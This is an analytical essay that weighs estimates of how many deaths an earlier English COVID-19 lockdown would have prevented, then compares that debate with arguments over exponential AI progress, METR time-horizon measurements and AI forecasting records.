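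The comparison therefore gives only modest support to the claim that misjudged growth caused delay. New Zealand's officials wrote down a doubling time, corrected for the infections they had missed and acted within days, which shows that a government can respond to a forecast rather than to deaths. But Britain also had a doubling time and still delayed. In the United States, the failure of late February was mostly one of measurement, possibly made worse by a wish to reassure. Better intuition about growth would have helped Trump only if he had first doubted the count of 15 cases, which he had good reason to do because fewer than 500 people had been tested.

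## How many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented

Researchers have used models to estimate how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented, because countries differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to show this. For England, Hallett relied on an estimate of about 23,000 fewer deaths if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. Simple arithmetic gives a much larger number, while a rival reconstruction of the epidemic suggests that infections were already falling when the lockdown began.

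### The simple calculation

Suppose that infections grow at a steady rate until a lockdown begins and then shrink at a steady rate. If i people catch the virus on the day it begins, g is the daily rate of growth and h the daily rate of decline, the whole wave infects roughly

i × (1/g + 1/h)

people. The term i/g counts infections before the lockdown and i/h those after it. Both are proportional to i, so halving the number of daily infections at the start of the lockdown halves the whole wave.

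If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week, so a lockdown a week earlier would start with a fifth of the daily infections and end with a fifth of the total. If the same share of infected people die, it would prevent about 80% of the deaths. A lockdown two weeks earlier would prevent about 96%.

The share of deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented depends on the doubling time. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) estimates from death registrations that the British epidemic initially grew at a rate of 0.254 a day, doubling every 2.7 days. At that rate, a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 83% of deaths. With the five-day doubling time that SAGE was using in mid-March, the figure is 62%, so even a minister who trusted SAGE's estimate could have worked out that a week of unchecked growth would more than double the death toll.

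But people were limiting the growth before the lockdown. The government had advised them to avoid social contact from 16 March, a week earlier, and many were already changing their behaviour. The calculation assumes that everyone kept meeting as usual during that week.

### The Inquiry's 23,000

Hallett's figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths is a 48% reduction in deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. It assumes a lockdown on 16 March, according to *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025), an article for the British Medical Association. It counts all deaths attributed to the delay, which had several causes besides misjudged growth.

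Hallett did not name a model in the statement, but the number probably comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. This team, based mainly at Imperial College London, estimated that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, a difference of exactly 23,000. That is a 47% reduction rather than 48%, which could be due to rounding. Neil Ferguson, a member of the team, had said in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier could have halved the death toll.

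The team's model divides the population of each of seven English regions by age and stage of infection. People move from susceptible to infected, then to infectious, and some go on to a hospital ward, intensive care or death. The model tracks care homes separately. The length of each hospital stage and the chance of reaching it come from the records of 17,702 patients.

Nobody observed how fast the virus was spreading, so the researchers estimated it with a model. In the model, the transmission rate followed straight lines that could change slope only on certain dates, mostly those of government decisions. The researchers ran the model with many different sets of rates and compared the results with recorded deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibodies in donated blood. The sets that fitted best gave a range of plausible histories. They then changed the date of the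 lockdown, ran the model again and counted the simulated deaths.

In the model, transmission slowed after the advice of 16 March, but each case still infected more than one other person until the lockdown. Locking down a week earlier prevents 48% of deaths rather than 80%, mainly because it replaces a week in which growth had already slowed.

Slower growth may not be the whole explanation. In the same model, locking down a week earlier would have divided deaths by 1.9, while locking down a week later would have multiplied them by 2.7, to 132,800. If growth was slowing, the later lockdown should have changed deaths by a smaller factor than the earlier one. Some of the gap may be chance, because the ranges are wide (15,900 to 38,400 deaths for the earlier lockdown and 91,900 to 180,700 for the later one).

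Care homes may also have limited the benefit of an earlier lockdown. They accounted for about 28% of COVID-19 deaths by August, and the model suggests that infections kept rising inside them for a week or more after the lockdown, while already falling outside. A lockdown a week earlier would have done little for homes that already had an outbreak, though it would have prevented outbreaks in others.

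The regional results fit the idea that timing mattered most where the epidemic had started most recently. London's epidemic began about two weeks before the rest of the country's. Delaying lockdown by another week would have raised deaths by 117% in London, compared with 248% in the North East and Yorkshire. A national lockdown date set by the state of London's hospitals was therefore late for London but came at an earlier stage of the epidemic elsewhere.

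### Moving the advice as well as the law

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that starting both the advice to keep apart and the lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 74% of confirmed cases in England by 1 June 2020.

Arnold and colleagues used a much simpler method than the Imperial model. If cases grow exponentially, a graph of each day's new cases against the running total is a straight line, and its slope gives the growth rate. They used tests of hospital patients and health workers, because the rules for testing these groups had been fairly stable, and looked for the dates on which the slope changed. Confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day until 20–23 March, then by about 6% a day until early April, and then shrank by about 4% a day. Allowing for the delay between infection and testing,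 the researchers attributed the two changes to the advice and the lockdown. They then moved both changes a week earlier and simulated the epidemic 100,000 times.

The share of deaths prevented follows almost directly from the first growth rate. If cases multiply by 1.21 a day, they grow 3.8-fold in a week, so locking down a week earlier would have prevented 1 − 1/3.8, or 74%, of deaths. Over two weeks cases grow 14-fold, which gives the study's figure of 93%. This is in effect the simple calculation with a doubling time of 3.6 days.

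With the same growth rates, moving only the lockdown a week earlier would have removed a week in which cases grew by a factor of 1.06 a day, and cases would have been roughly 35–40% lower. The Inquiry's 48% and Arnold and colleagues' 74% conflict less than they seem to, because most of the difference comes from which measures start early.

Arnold and colleagues estimated that an earlier lockdown would have prevented about 34,000 deaths, about 21,000 of them in hospitals. They trust these figures less than those for cases, because they assumed that the same share of confirmed cases would have died as actually did. They say this assumption is especially doubtful for care homes, where a lack of protective equipment and the transfer of hospital patients drove outbreaks that social distancing could do little to stop.

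### The United States, China and Germany

Arnold and colleagues also cite a study of the United States by Pei, Kandula and Shaman. It estimated that starting measures a week earlier would have prevented 57% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths up to 3 May 2020, and that starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89% of both.

| Estimate | What starts earlier | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
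|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day doubling | Everything | 80% of deaths | 96% of deaths |
| Knock and colleagues, England | Lockdown | 47% of deaths | – |
| Arnold and colleagues, England | Advice and lockdown | 74% of cases | 93% of cases |
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman, United States | Control measures | 54% of deaths | 89% of deaths |

The American figures imply that growth had slowed before the measures took hold. If acting a week earlier would have prevented 57% of infections, that week's delay multiplied them by 2.3, a doubling time of nearly six days. The week before that multiplied them by 3.9, a doubling time of about three and a half days. People may have begun to keep their distance without orders, though the states also acted at different times.

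Models of China and Germany come closer to the simple calculation. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports that Yang and colleagues estimated China would have had 40,991 cases by the end of April if it had acted five days earlier, and 351,874 if it had acted five days later. The second figure is 8.6 times the first, which over ten days means one doubling every 3.2 days. For Germany, the review reports that Dehning and colleagues found that a five-day shift changed total cases at least threefold. Their study, *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, used a spreading rate of 0.41 and a recovery rate of 0.12 a day for the initial phase, which means cases doubled every 2.4 days.

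Both models assume that the epidemic keeps growing at its early rate until the measures start, so they inevitably give roughly the same answer as the formula. Their agreement with it is therefore not independent confirmation. The models leave out the possibility that people would have changed their behavior before the measures started.

### Were infections already falling?

In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020), Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, argued that infections in Britain were probably in substantial decline before the lockdown took effect on 24 March. He worked backwards from deaths because doctors recorded them far more consistently than cases. He used studies of patients who died to estimate how the time from infection to death varies, then searched for the smoothest history of infections that would produce the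 observed daily deaths.

The method has to allow for variation in the time from infection to death, because subtracting an average delay from every death would blur a sharp peak in infections. Early in an epidemic, most of the people who have already died did so quickly. A later version of the work used a median delay of about 23 days, based on more than 24,000 patients.

Wood's method looked for a smooth history of infections, which might hide a sudden drop on the day of the lockdown. To check, he tested it on an invented epidemic that doubled every three days until lockdown and then fell at once by 80%. The method placed the peak two or three days before the lockdown, when the true peak was the day before. After he adjusted it to allow a sharp change around the lockdown, it placed the invented peak correctly. For the real deaths, the adjusted method still put the most likely peak in infections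 earlier, and the adjustment moved the estimated peak by only one day.

Independent evidence supports Wood. REACT-2, a survey of a random sample of English people, asked those with antibodies when their symptoms had started. Moving those dates back by 5.8 days, the average time from infection to symptoms, also puts the peak in infections before the lockdown. People may misremember dates, and some probably counted an ordinary winter cough as COVID-19, which would inflate the early numbers. Wood and his colleagues later concluded that there were too few such cases to account for the decline.

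Infections in Sweden, which never imposed a full lockdown, seem to have peaked only a day or two after Britain's. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to ten European countries. Infections started to fall when the lockdown began only in the first Belgian lockdown and the second Italian one. In the other waves, infections peaked before the lockdown or fell without a full one.

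Wood and colleagues explain why so many people came to believe that the lockdown caused cases and deaths to fall. Governments impose lockdowns as a last resort, while cases and deaths are still rising, and those numbers eventually fall. The same sequence would appear whether or not the lockdown caused the fall. On 23 March, deaths were still rising because of infections from weeks before. This made the advice of 16 March look useless, although it was too early to tell from deaths whether it was working. The same lag in the data had made the epidemic look small in early March.

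### The dispute with the modellers

In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, the statisticians Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the Imperial model. They replaced the straight lines between policy dates with a flexible curve and changed some of the assumed delays to match the studies that Knock and colleagues had cited. They reached the opposite conclusion about March, finding that the reproduction number probably fell below one some days before the lockdown. They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate how many deaths a different date would have prevented.

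Their main objection is that the model can't reproduce how transmission changes after a lockdown. Most people stay at home and soon have nobody left to infect, while key workers keep passing the virus on. The average reproduction number should therefore drop and then recover slightly, as the remaining infections become concentrated among key workers. The model only allows transmission to change in straight lines between a few dates, so it can't follow this dip and may compensate by putting too much transmission before the lockdown. It also had no date between 16 and 23 March on which the trend in transmission could change, although schools and pubs closed on the 20th.

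Knock and colleagues base their case on a broad set of data, fitting their model to deaths, hospital figures, infection surveys and antibody tests together. They also cite two other British modelling studies, which likewise found that only national lockdowns consistently brought the reproduction number below one. Wood and Wit had a good reason to leave out the routine test results, because the rules for who could get a test kept changing. But they also changed several parts of the model at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from the flexible curve.

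Wood's method may also date the peak in infections too early. Patients who caught the virus in hospital were already ill and tended to die sooner, so if the method assumes the usual delay between infection and death, it dates their infections earlier than they happened. Wood accepts that he could not remove these patients from the data, but he thinks there would have to be a great many of them to change the conclusion. Hospital infections accounted for about a quarter of hospital cases at times, according to reports that Wood and Wit cite, so the problem may not be small. REACT-2 sampled the general population, so it doesn't share this problem, and its peak also came before the lockdown.

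The argument continued after the pandemic. The Royal Statistical Society discussed Wood and colleagues' paper at a meeting in April 2025. Its journal published the paper online that July and later printed responses, including *Edward Hill's contribution to the Discussion* (Hill, 2026). The Inquiry adopted the figure of 23,000 four months after the paper appeared online.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejects the criticism that the governments were wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March, saying that without it, growing transmission would have caused an unacceptable loss of life. This is hard to reconcile with Hallett's view that introducing the measures of 16 March sooner might have made the lockdown unnecessary. If each case still infected more than one other person under those measures, introducing them earlier would only have delayed hospitals filling up. To make a lockdown unnecessary, the measures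 would have had to stop the growth almost by themselves. Wood thinks they did, but Knock and colleagues disagree. With fewer cases, contact tracing might have made up a small shortfall, but Britain had little capacity for it.

### What voluntary behaviour does to the estimates

Wood credits the early fall in infections to the measures before lockdown and "possibly the spontaneous reactions to rising deaths and cases". The difference matters for estimating the effect of delay. Earlier advice would have brought the benefit forward if people stayed at home because the government advised it, but people who were reacting to the news from Italy and the deaths in London might have stayed at home on the same day whatever the government said.

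The evidence does not separate the effect of voluntary caution from that of government measures. The collapse in London travel just before the lockdown could reflect either, because the government had already advised people to avoid travel, and schools, pubs and restaurants had just closed. Sweden also combined restrictions with voluntary caution. An Imperial model had predicted about 35,000 deaths there in the first wave if the whole population practised distancing, and the actual number was below 6,000. Wood and colleagues use this comparison to test what the models predicted without a lockdown. The prediction was far too high, but that doesn't show whether people's own caution or the milder rules had more effect than the modellers assumed.

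*Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of the island of Ireland, estimates that starting lockdowns one or two weeks earlier would have reduced hospital admissions over the following 50 days in most cases. But starting the second lockdown one week earlier would have had no clear effect on either side of the border, because people had already been reducing their contacts and there was less growth for the lockdown to prevent.

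For England, the estimate depends mostly on how infections changed between 16 and 23 March. The table shows the simple calculation for six possibilities. In each, infections double every three days until 16 March, the lockdown takes effect immediately, and infections then fall by 4% a day, as confirmed cases did in Arnold and colleagues' analysis.

| Infections from 16 to 23 March | Deaths that a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented |
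|---|---|
| Doubled every three days | 80% |
| Doubled every five days | 64% |
| Doubled once | 55% |
| Doubled every three days until 18 March, then fell 2% a day | 42% |
| Stayed level | 20% |
| Fell 2% a day | 10% |

The fourth row shows that even if Wood is right about the peak, the Inquiry may not be far wrong about the deaths. Two more days of rapid growth multiply the epidemic by 1.6, and it then shrinks much more slowly than it would under a lockdown. A lockdown on 16 March would have prevented both the extra growth and the slow decline. If transmission had already slowed a lot by 16 March, the number of deaths prevented would be closer to the figures in the last two rows, which are still several thousand.

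Wood himself says that his analysis does not show what would have happened without a lockdown, and that the lockdown can only have reduced transmission further. He also doubts that any epidemic model can answer the question. But a government still has to choose a date, and a decision to wait a week also depends on a guess about how infections will change in that week.

### Shorter restrictions and a later wave

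An earlier lockdown might also have been shorter. Arnold and colleagues estimated that daily confirmed cases took 69 days of lockdown to fall to their level on 1 June. If the advice and the lockdown had both come a week earlier, reaching that level would have taken 35 days. If both had come two weeks earlier, cases would never have risen above that level.

An earlier lockdown would have been shorter, because the epidemic grew much faster than it shrank. Each day of 21% growth takes almost five days of 4% decline to undo, so a week's delay adds about 33 days to the lockdown. This argument for acting early applies even to a government that cares only about keeping businesses open. The difference is smaller if growth had already slowed. If infections rose only 1.7-fold in the week before lockdown, locking down a week earlier would have shortened the lockdown by about two weeks and, by the calculation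 behind the table, prevented about 48% of deaths.

A smaller first wave would also have left more people without immunity. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave. They estimate that each case infected 0.88 others during the November lockdown, but would have infected 1.05 if nobody had been immune. Some of that immunity came from the spring, so if fewer people had been infected then, the November restrictions might barely have reduced infections. Wood and colleagues see signs of the same effect in Portugal, Denmark and Switzerland, which had small first waves and larger second ones.

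The estimate of 23,000 prevented deaths covers only the period up to 1 July, so it does not account for people who would have survived the spring and died in the autumn. But people infected later were less likely to die. In the model, the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% by its end, partly because hospitals had learned to treat the disease better. Knock and colleagues add that earlier restrictions in the autumn could have prevented the larger second wave.

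Wood and colleagues think the restrictions were too costly. They assume that the whole British response saved at most 300,000 people, each with about ten years left to live, and cost at least £1 trillion in borrowing and lost economic activity. That comes to more than £300,000 for each year of life saved, over ten times what the National Health Service usually accepts for a new medicine. They also argue that economic shocks shorten lives, since the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor areas widened after the 2008 financial crisis.

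The £1 trillion includes losses that would have happened without a lockdown, as Wood and colleagues partly acknowledge. If people were already avoiding shops and offices, as Wood suspects, the lockdown can't have caused all of the damage. The comparison is also about whether to restrict people at all, so it is little help in deciding when to start. If a lockdown was going to happen, starting it earlier would probably have cost less and saved more lives. If the advice of 16 March was enough on its own, the cheapest choice was to give it sooner. Hallett notes that this would at least have left time to find out whether the advice was working.

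## The claim that AI progress is being misread as COVID-19 was

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared the public debate about AI to the early weeks of the pandemic in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a post on his website. He wrote that politicians and journalists kept treating COVID-19 as a remote or local problem long after anyone could have worked out its timing and scale by extending the curve. He thought people were repeating the mistake with AI when they saw that it still made programming errors and concluded that it would never program as well as a person or would never matter much. He expected AI models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

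Five months later, Shumer (2026) made the same comparison to a far larger audience in *Something big is happening in AI*. He is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells AI writing software. He asked readers to recall February 2020, when people stockpiling toilet paper seemed like cranks, and wrote that AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase. The Free Press' *Are We at an AI Precipice?* reports that the essay drew more than 80 million views and urged everyone to start using AI at work and get their finances in order.

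Both men work for companies that gain when people believe in rapid AI progress, so it makes sense to look for evidence from outside those companies. Both rely on the same outside source, a chart from the research group METR.

According to Velikov's summary of *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer also thinks most people judge AI by what they tried in 2023 and 2024. This is like forgetting the reporting lag in an epidemic, and even people who understand exponential growth can make this mistake. If AI's abilities doubled every four months, an 18-month-old impression would be out by a factor of about 23. These people would need to try a current model, because a lesson on exponential growth would not update their impression.

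### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people as they do them. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and scores the results automatically. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, who dispute METR's conclusions, set out the formula it fits for each model, which amounts to

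p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, or that it can do every shorter task.

METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against each model's release date. In its original paper of March 2025, the leading models fell very close to a straight line, which on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth.

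The table combines values from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert). The brackets give METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
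| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

On this measure, the eight-hour day that Schrittwieser expected by mid-2026 arrived in February.

### Seven months, four months or three

The original paper put the doubling time at about seven months from 2019 onwards. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models. On the new data, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a modelling error, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the doubling time since 2024 is probably a little longer than 89 days.

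The choice between these doubling times matters as much as SAGE's choice between five days and three. Over two years, a horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months, 48-fold if every 131 days, and 300-fold if every 89 days. All three rates are exponential, so people who fully understand exponential growth can still make very different forecasts for 2028.

Some people who take the fast trend seriously still expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, estimates that horizons have lately grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error on which companies had been spending very little. They could multiply that spending quickly only while it was a small share of the total, so the post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

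The human timings behind the chart are a weak point, but they affect the horizons more than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every treatment of the uncertainty in those timings that it tested. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, those tasks look easier than they are, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows.

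### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. If a model completes most of the long tasks, METR has almost none left that could show its upper limit. Cotra, who works at METR, says the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated", and since May METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has described readings above 16 hours as unreliable.

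Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. A saturated test is equally bad at detecting a slowdown, because models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours would get much the same score.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In November 2026, METR tried to improve its measurements by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models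 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### An S-curve that had already turned

Ge and colleagues accept that AI improved quickly but dispute that the improvement is exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that its turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

They also offer a reason. In their account, two technologies multiply each other. One is the base model, which companies improved by using more data and bigger networks. The other is reasoning, the practice since late 2024 of training models to work through a problem in steps. Each follows its own S-curve:

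h = γ1 × b × (1 + γ2 × r)

where b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves that take off one after another looks exponential until the last one turns, and then levels off. Their fit puts the turning point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of the same size, progress would then stall.

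Ge and colleagues found that a single S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, but this was almost bound to happen because they scored both curves by the standard they had used to fit their own. They chose the S-curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in its logarithm. Measuring errors in the horizon itself also gives most of the weight to a handful of recent models with long horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they want to show only that a plateau is a plausible alternative.

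The single curve was wrong, because later models have exceeded its ceiling. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. At the time, METR estimated time horizons of about two hours or less for the leading models of mid-2025, so the ceiling is about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. METR's revised tasks give the same models somewhat longer horizons, which explains part of the gap, but even the low end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours.

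The two-part model is harder to dismiss. Its forecast stays close to METR's original trend until about 3 July 2026, so AI models from the spring could not refute it. After June 2026, it allows better reasoning to add at most one more doubling. The evidence since then points against a plateau, but it is thin. It includes METR's November findings and a METR report on Anthropic from the same month, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The report found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A levelling-off that began in July might not be visible yet.

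### Were the sceptics blind to exponentials?

Two weeks after the S-curve paper appeared, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published a reply titled *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). It calls the repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness" and compares the public to beachgoers who carry on as the sea draws back before a tsunami. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic debunked the S-curve paper "in real time" by releasing new models the day it was published.

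FAI was right about the single curve, though the releases weren't evidence for it until METR had measured them. Its diagnosis of exponential growth bias is much less convincing. People with this bias unknowingly project growth that is too close to linear. Ge and colleagues wrote down the exponential, compared it with an alternative and gave reasons for preferring the alternative. Their forecast may be wrong, but the mistake would be about whether the growth rate would last, and reminding them that exponentials grow fast would not correct it.

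People do call the end of exponential growth too early, for reasons that may have little to do with bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects examples, including repeated forecasts that the rate of solar installation would level off. Knowing that every exponential must end isn't enough to predict when it will. Constance Crozier showed during the pandemic how hard it is to estimate an S-curve from its early part. In *Constance Crozier*, swyx uses her demonstration to criticize people who write excited essays about exponentials, but it applies equally to anyone who claims to have found the turning point.

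### Benchmark tasks and real work

Other critics think METR's chart measures the wrong thing. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects grading them by how long they take a person. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He also lists ways the tasks differ from real work, which METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no task involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes.

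The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how difficult it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that the chart overstated the abilities of models from 2023 and 2024 and, if anything, understates those of later models.

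OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how far the benchmark is from real work by estimating how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, complete real research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are imprecise because each month has only two data points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The slow growth at 80% does agree with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon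 grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The chart overstates how much AI can do in a real research job, perhaps by a factor of eight or more. Whether that matters depends on the pace. If real work follows the same curve with a doubling time of five months, an eightfold gap is three doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by 15 months. If Naam is right about the more demanding standard, the gap will keep widening. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it should care about the 80% figure or an even higher one.

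### Better AI and a changed world

Shumer's critics mostly granted that AI was improving. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agree that it completes complex tasks at record speeds, but call Shumer's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. In November 2026 the political writer Richard Hanania argued that the people who predicted AI would get much better very fast had been proved right. He found it all the more puzzling that the predicted growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life had not come.

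*AI anxiety*, a reply to Shumer in the newsletter Faster, Please!, notes that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity and that fewer than one in five American business establishments use AI. It also argues that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If a new drug takes ten years, two of them in the laboratory, an AI that did the laboratory work instantly would shorten the wait by a fifth. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist makes the same point about clinical trials, although he thinks AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution did.

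The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their position on this distinction. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but did so as people and institutions adapted. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

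In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón contrasts COVID-19, which he describes as fast, biological and unaffected by institutions, with AI, which he says reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. He overstates the contrast when he adds that nobody needed a long essay to believe in COVID-19. In February 2020 many people did need persuading, and how fast the virus spread depended heavily on what they and their governments did. But if everyone carries on as before, a virus still spreads, while a new tool goes unused.

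The lack of upheaval from AI so far is weak evidence about the future, just as a count of ten deaths was early in the pandemic. But COVID-19 deaths trailed infections by about three weeks, while nobody knows how long a new AI ability takes to affect employment. Today's statistics would look much the same whether the effects were five years away or never coming. The argument from slow adoption also applies only to some uses, since a criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval to use a better hacking tool.

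### Extending an epidemic and extending a benchmark

An epidemic's growth follows from how many people each case infects, so epidemiologists can calculate roughly when immunity will stop it. No similar law explains the straight line on METR's chart. Companies have kept the trend going by spending more on chips and data and by finding new methods, and nobody knows how long they can continue.

Astral Codex Ten accepts this difference and proposes using Lindy's law for processes that nobody understands. This rule of thumb says that such processes tend to last about as long again as they already have. If AI's current growth began seven years ago, the chance that it continues for at least y more years is 7/(7 + y), which gives an even chance of another seven years and only a 22% chance of ending within two. But the result depends on the starting date. Ge and colleagues would say that the trend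 is now sustained by reasoning, which was about 17 months old when they wrote. Starting from that date, the same rule gives a 59% chance of an end within two years. Lindy's law can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what has been growing.

AI may be starting to grow by a mechanism more like an epidemic's, because more capable systems could speed up the research that produces their successors. METR's report on Anthropic attributes most of the company's acceleration as of October 2026 to AI itself, not to faster growth in computing power. But people still direct that research, and some of the evidence comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity. Nobody has measured an equivalent of the reproduction number for AI research, and it could fall as the easier ideas run out.

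The two curves also measure different things. Infections lead to deaths at a roughly known rate, so in March 2020 people could use the doubling time to estimate how many more deaths a week's delay would cause. There is no such rate for converting the length of tasks AI can complete into jobs, money or lives. An increase from 8 hours to 16 might change nothing in an office where a person still has to approve each step, or a great deal if it allowed the company to remove that person. If the trend on METR's chart holds, readers can estimate how much longer the tasks will be in a year, but not the consequences of having waited.

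## How forecasters have done on AI progress

Anyone who trusts METR's trend can easily calculate next year's time horizon. But written, dated forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, especially for test scores, much as disease modellers' forecasts of COVID-19 cases were in March 2020. Forecasters who expected the fastest progress have sometimes overestimated it. Exponential growth bias is only one possible cause of a low forecast.

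### Test scores since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a competition on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best AI scores on four tests each June from 2022 to 2025. One of the tests, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics contests, and the best AI at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. On June 30, researchers announced a score of 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Both scores were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. On the other two tests, which covered image and video recognition, the forecasts were within four percentage points of the best scores, and one was too high.

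The forecasters missed a jump in MATH scores even though they expected roughly exponential growth. They predicted 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so they expected the score to multiply by 1.5 to 1.8 each year, and straight-line thinking doesn't explain their error. Better pay would probably not have helped much. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score as high as the actual result even by 2026.

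Forecasts improved the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the June 2023 MATH score, 69.6%, fell near the middle of the range Steinhardt had published in advance, and that Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU again, with a median forecast of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

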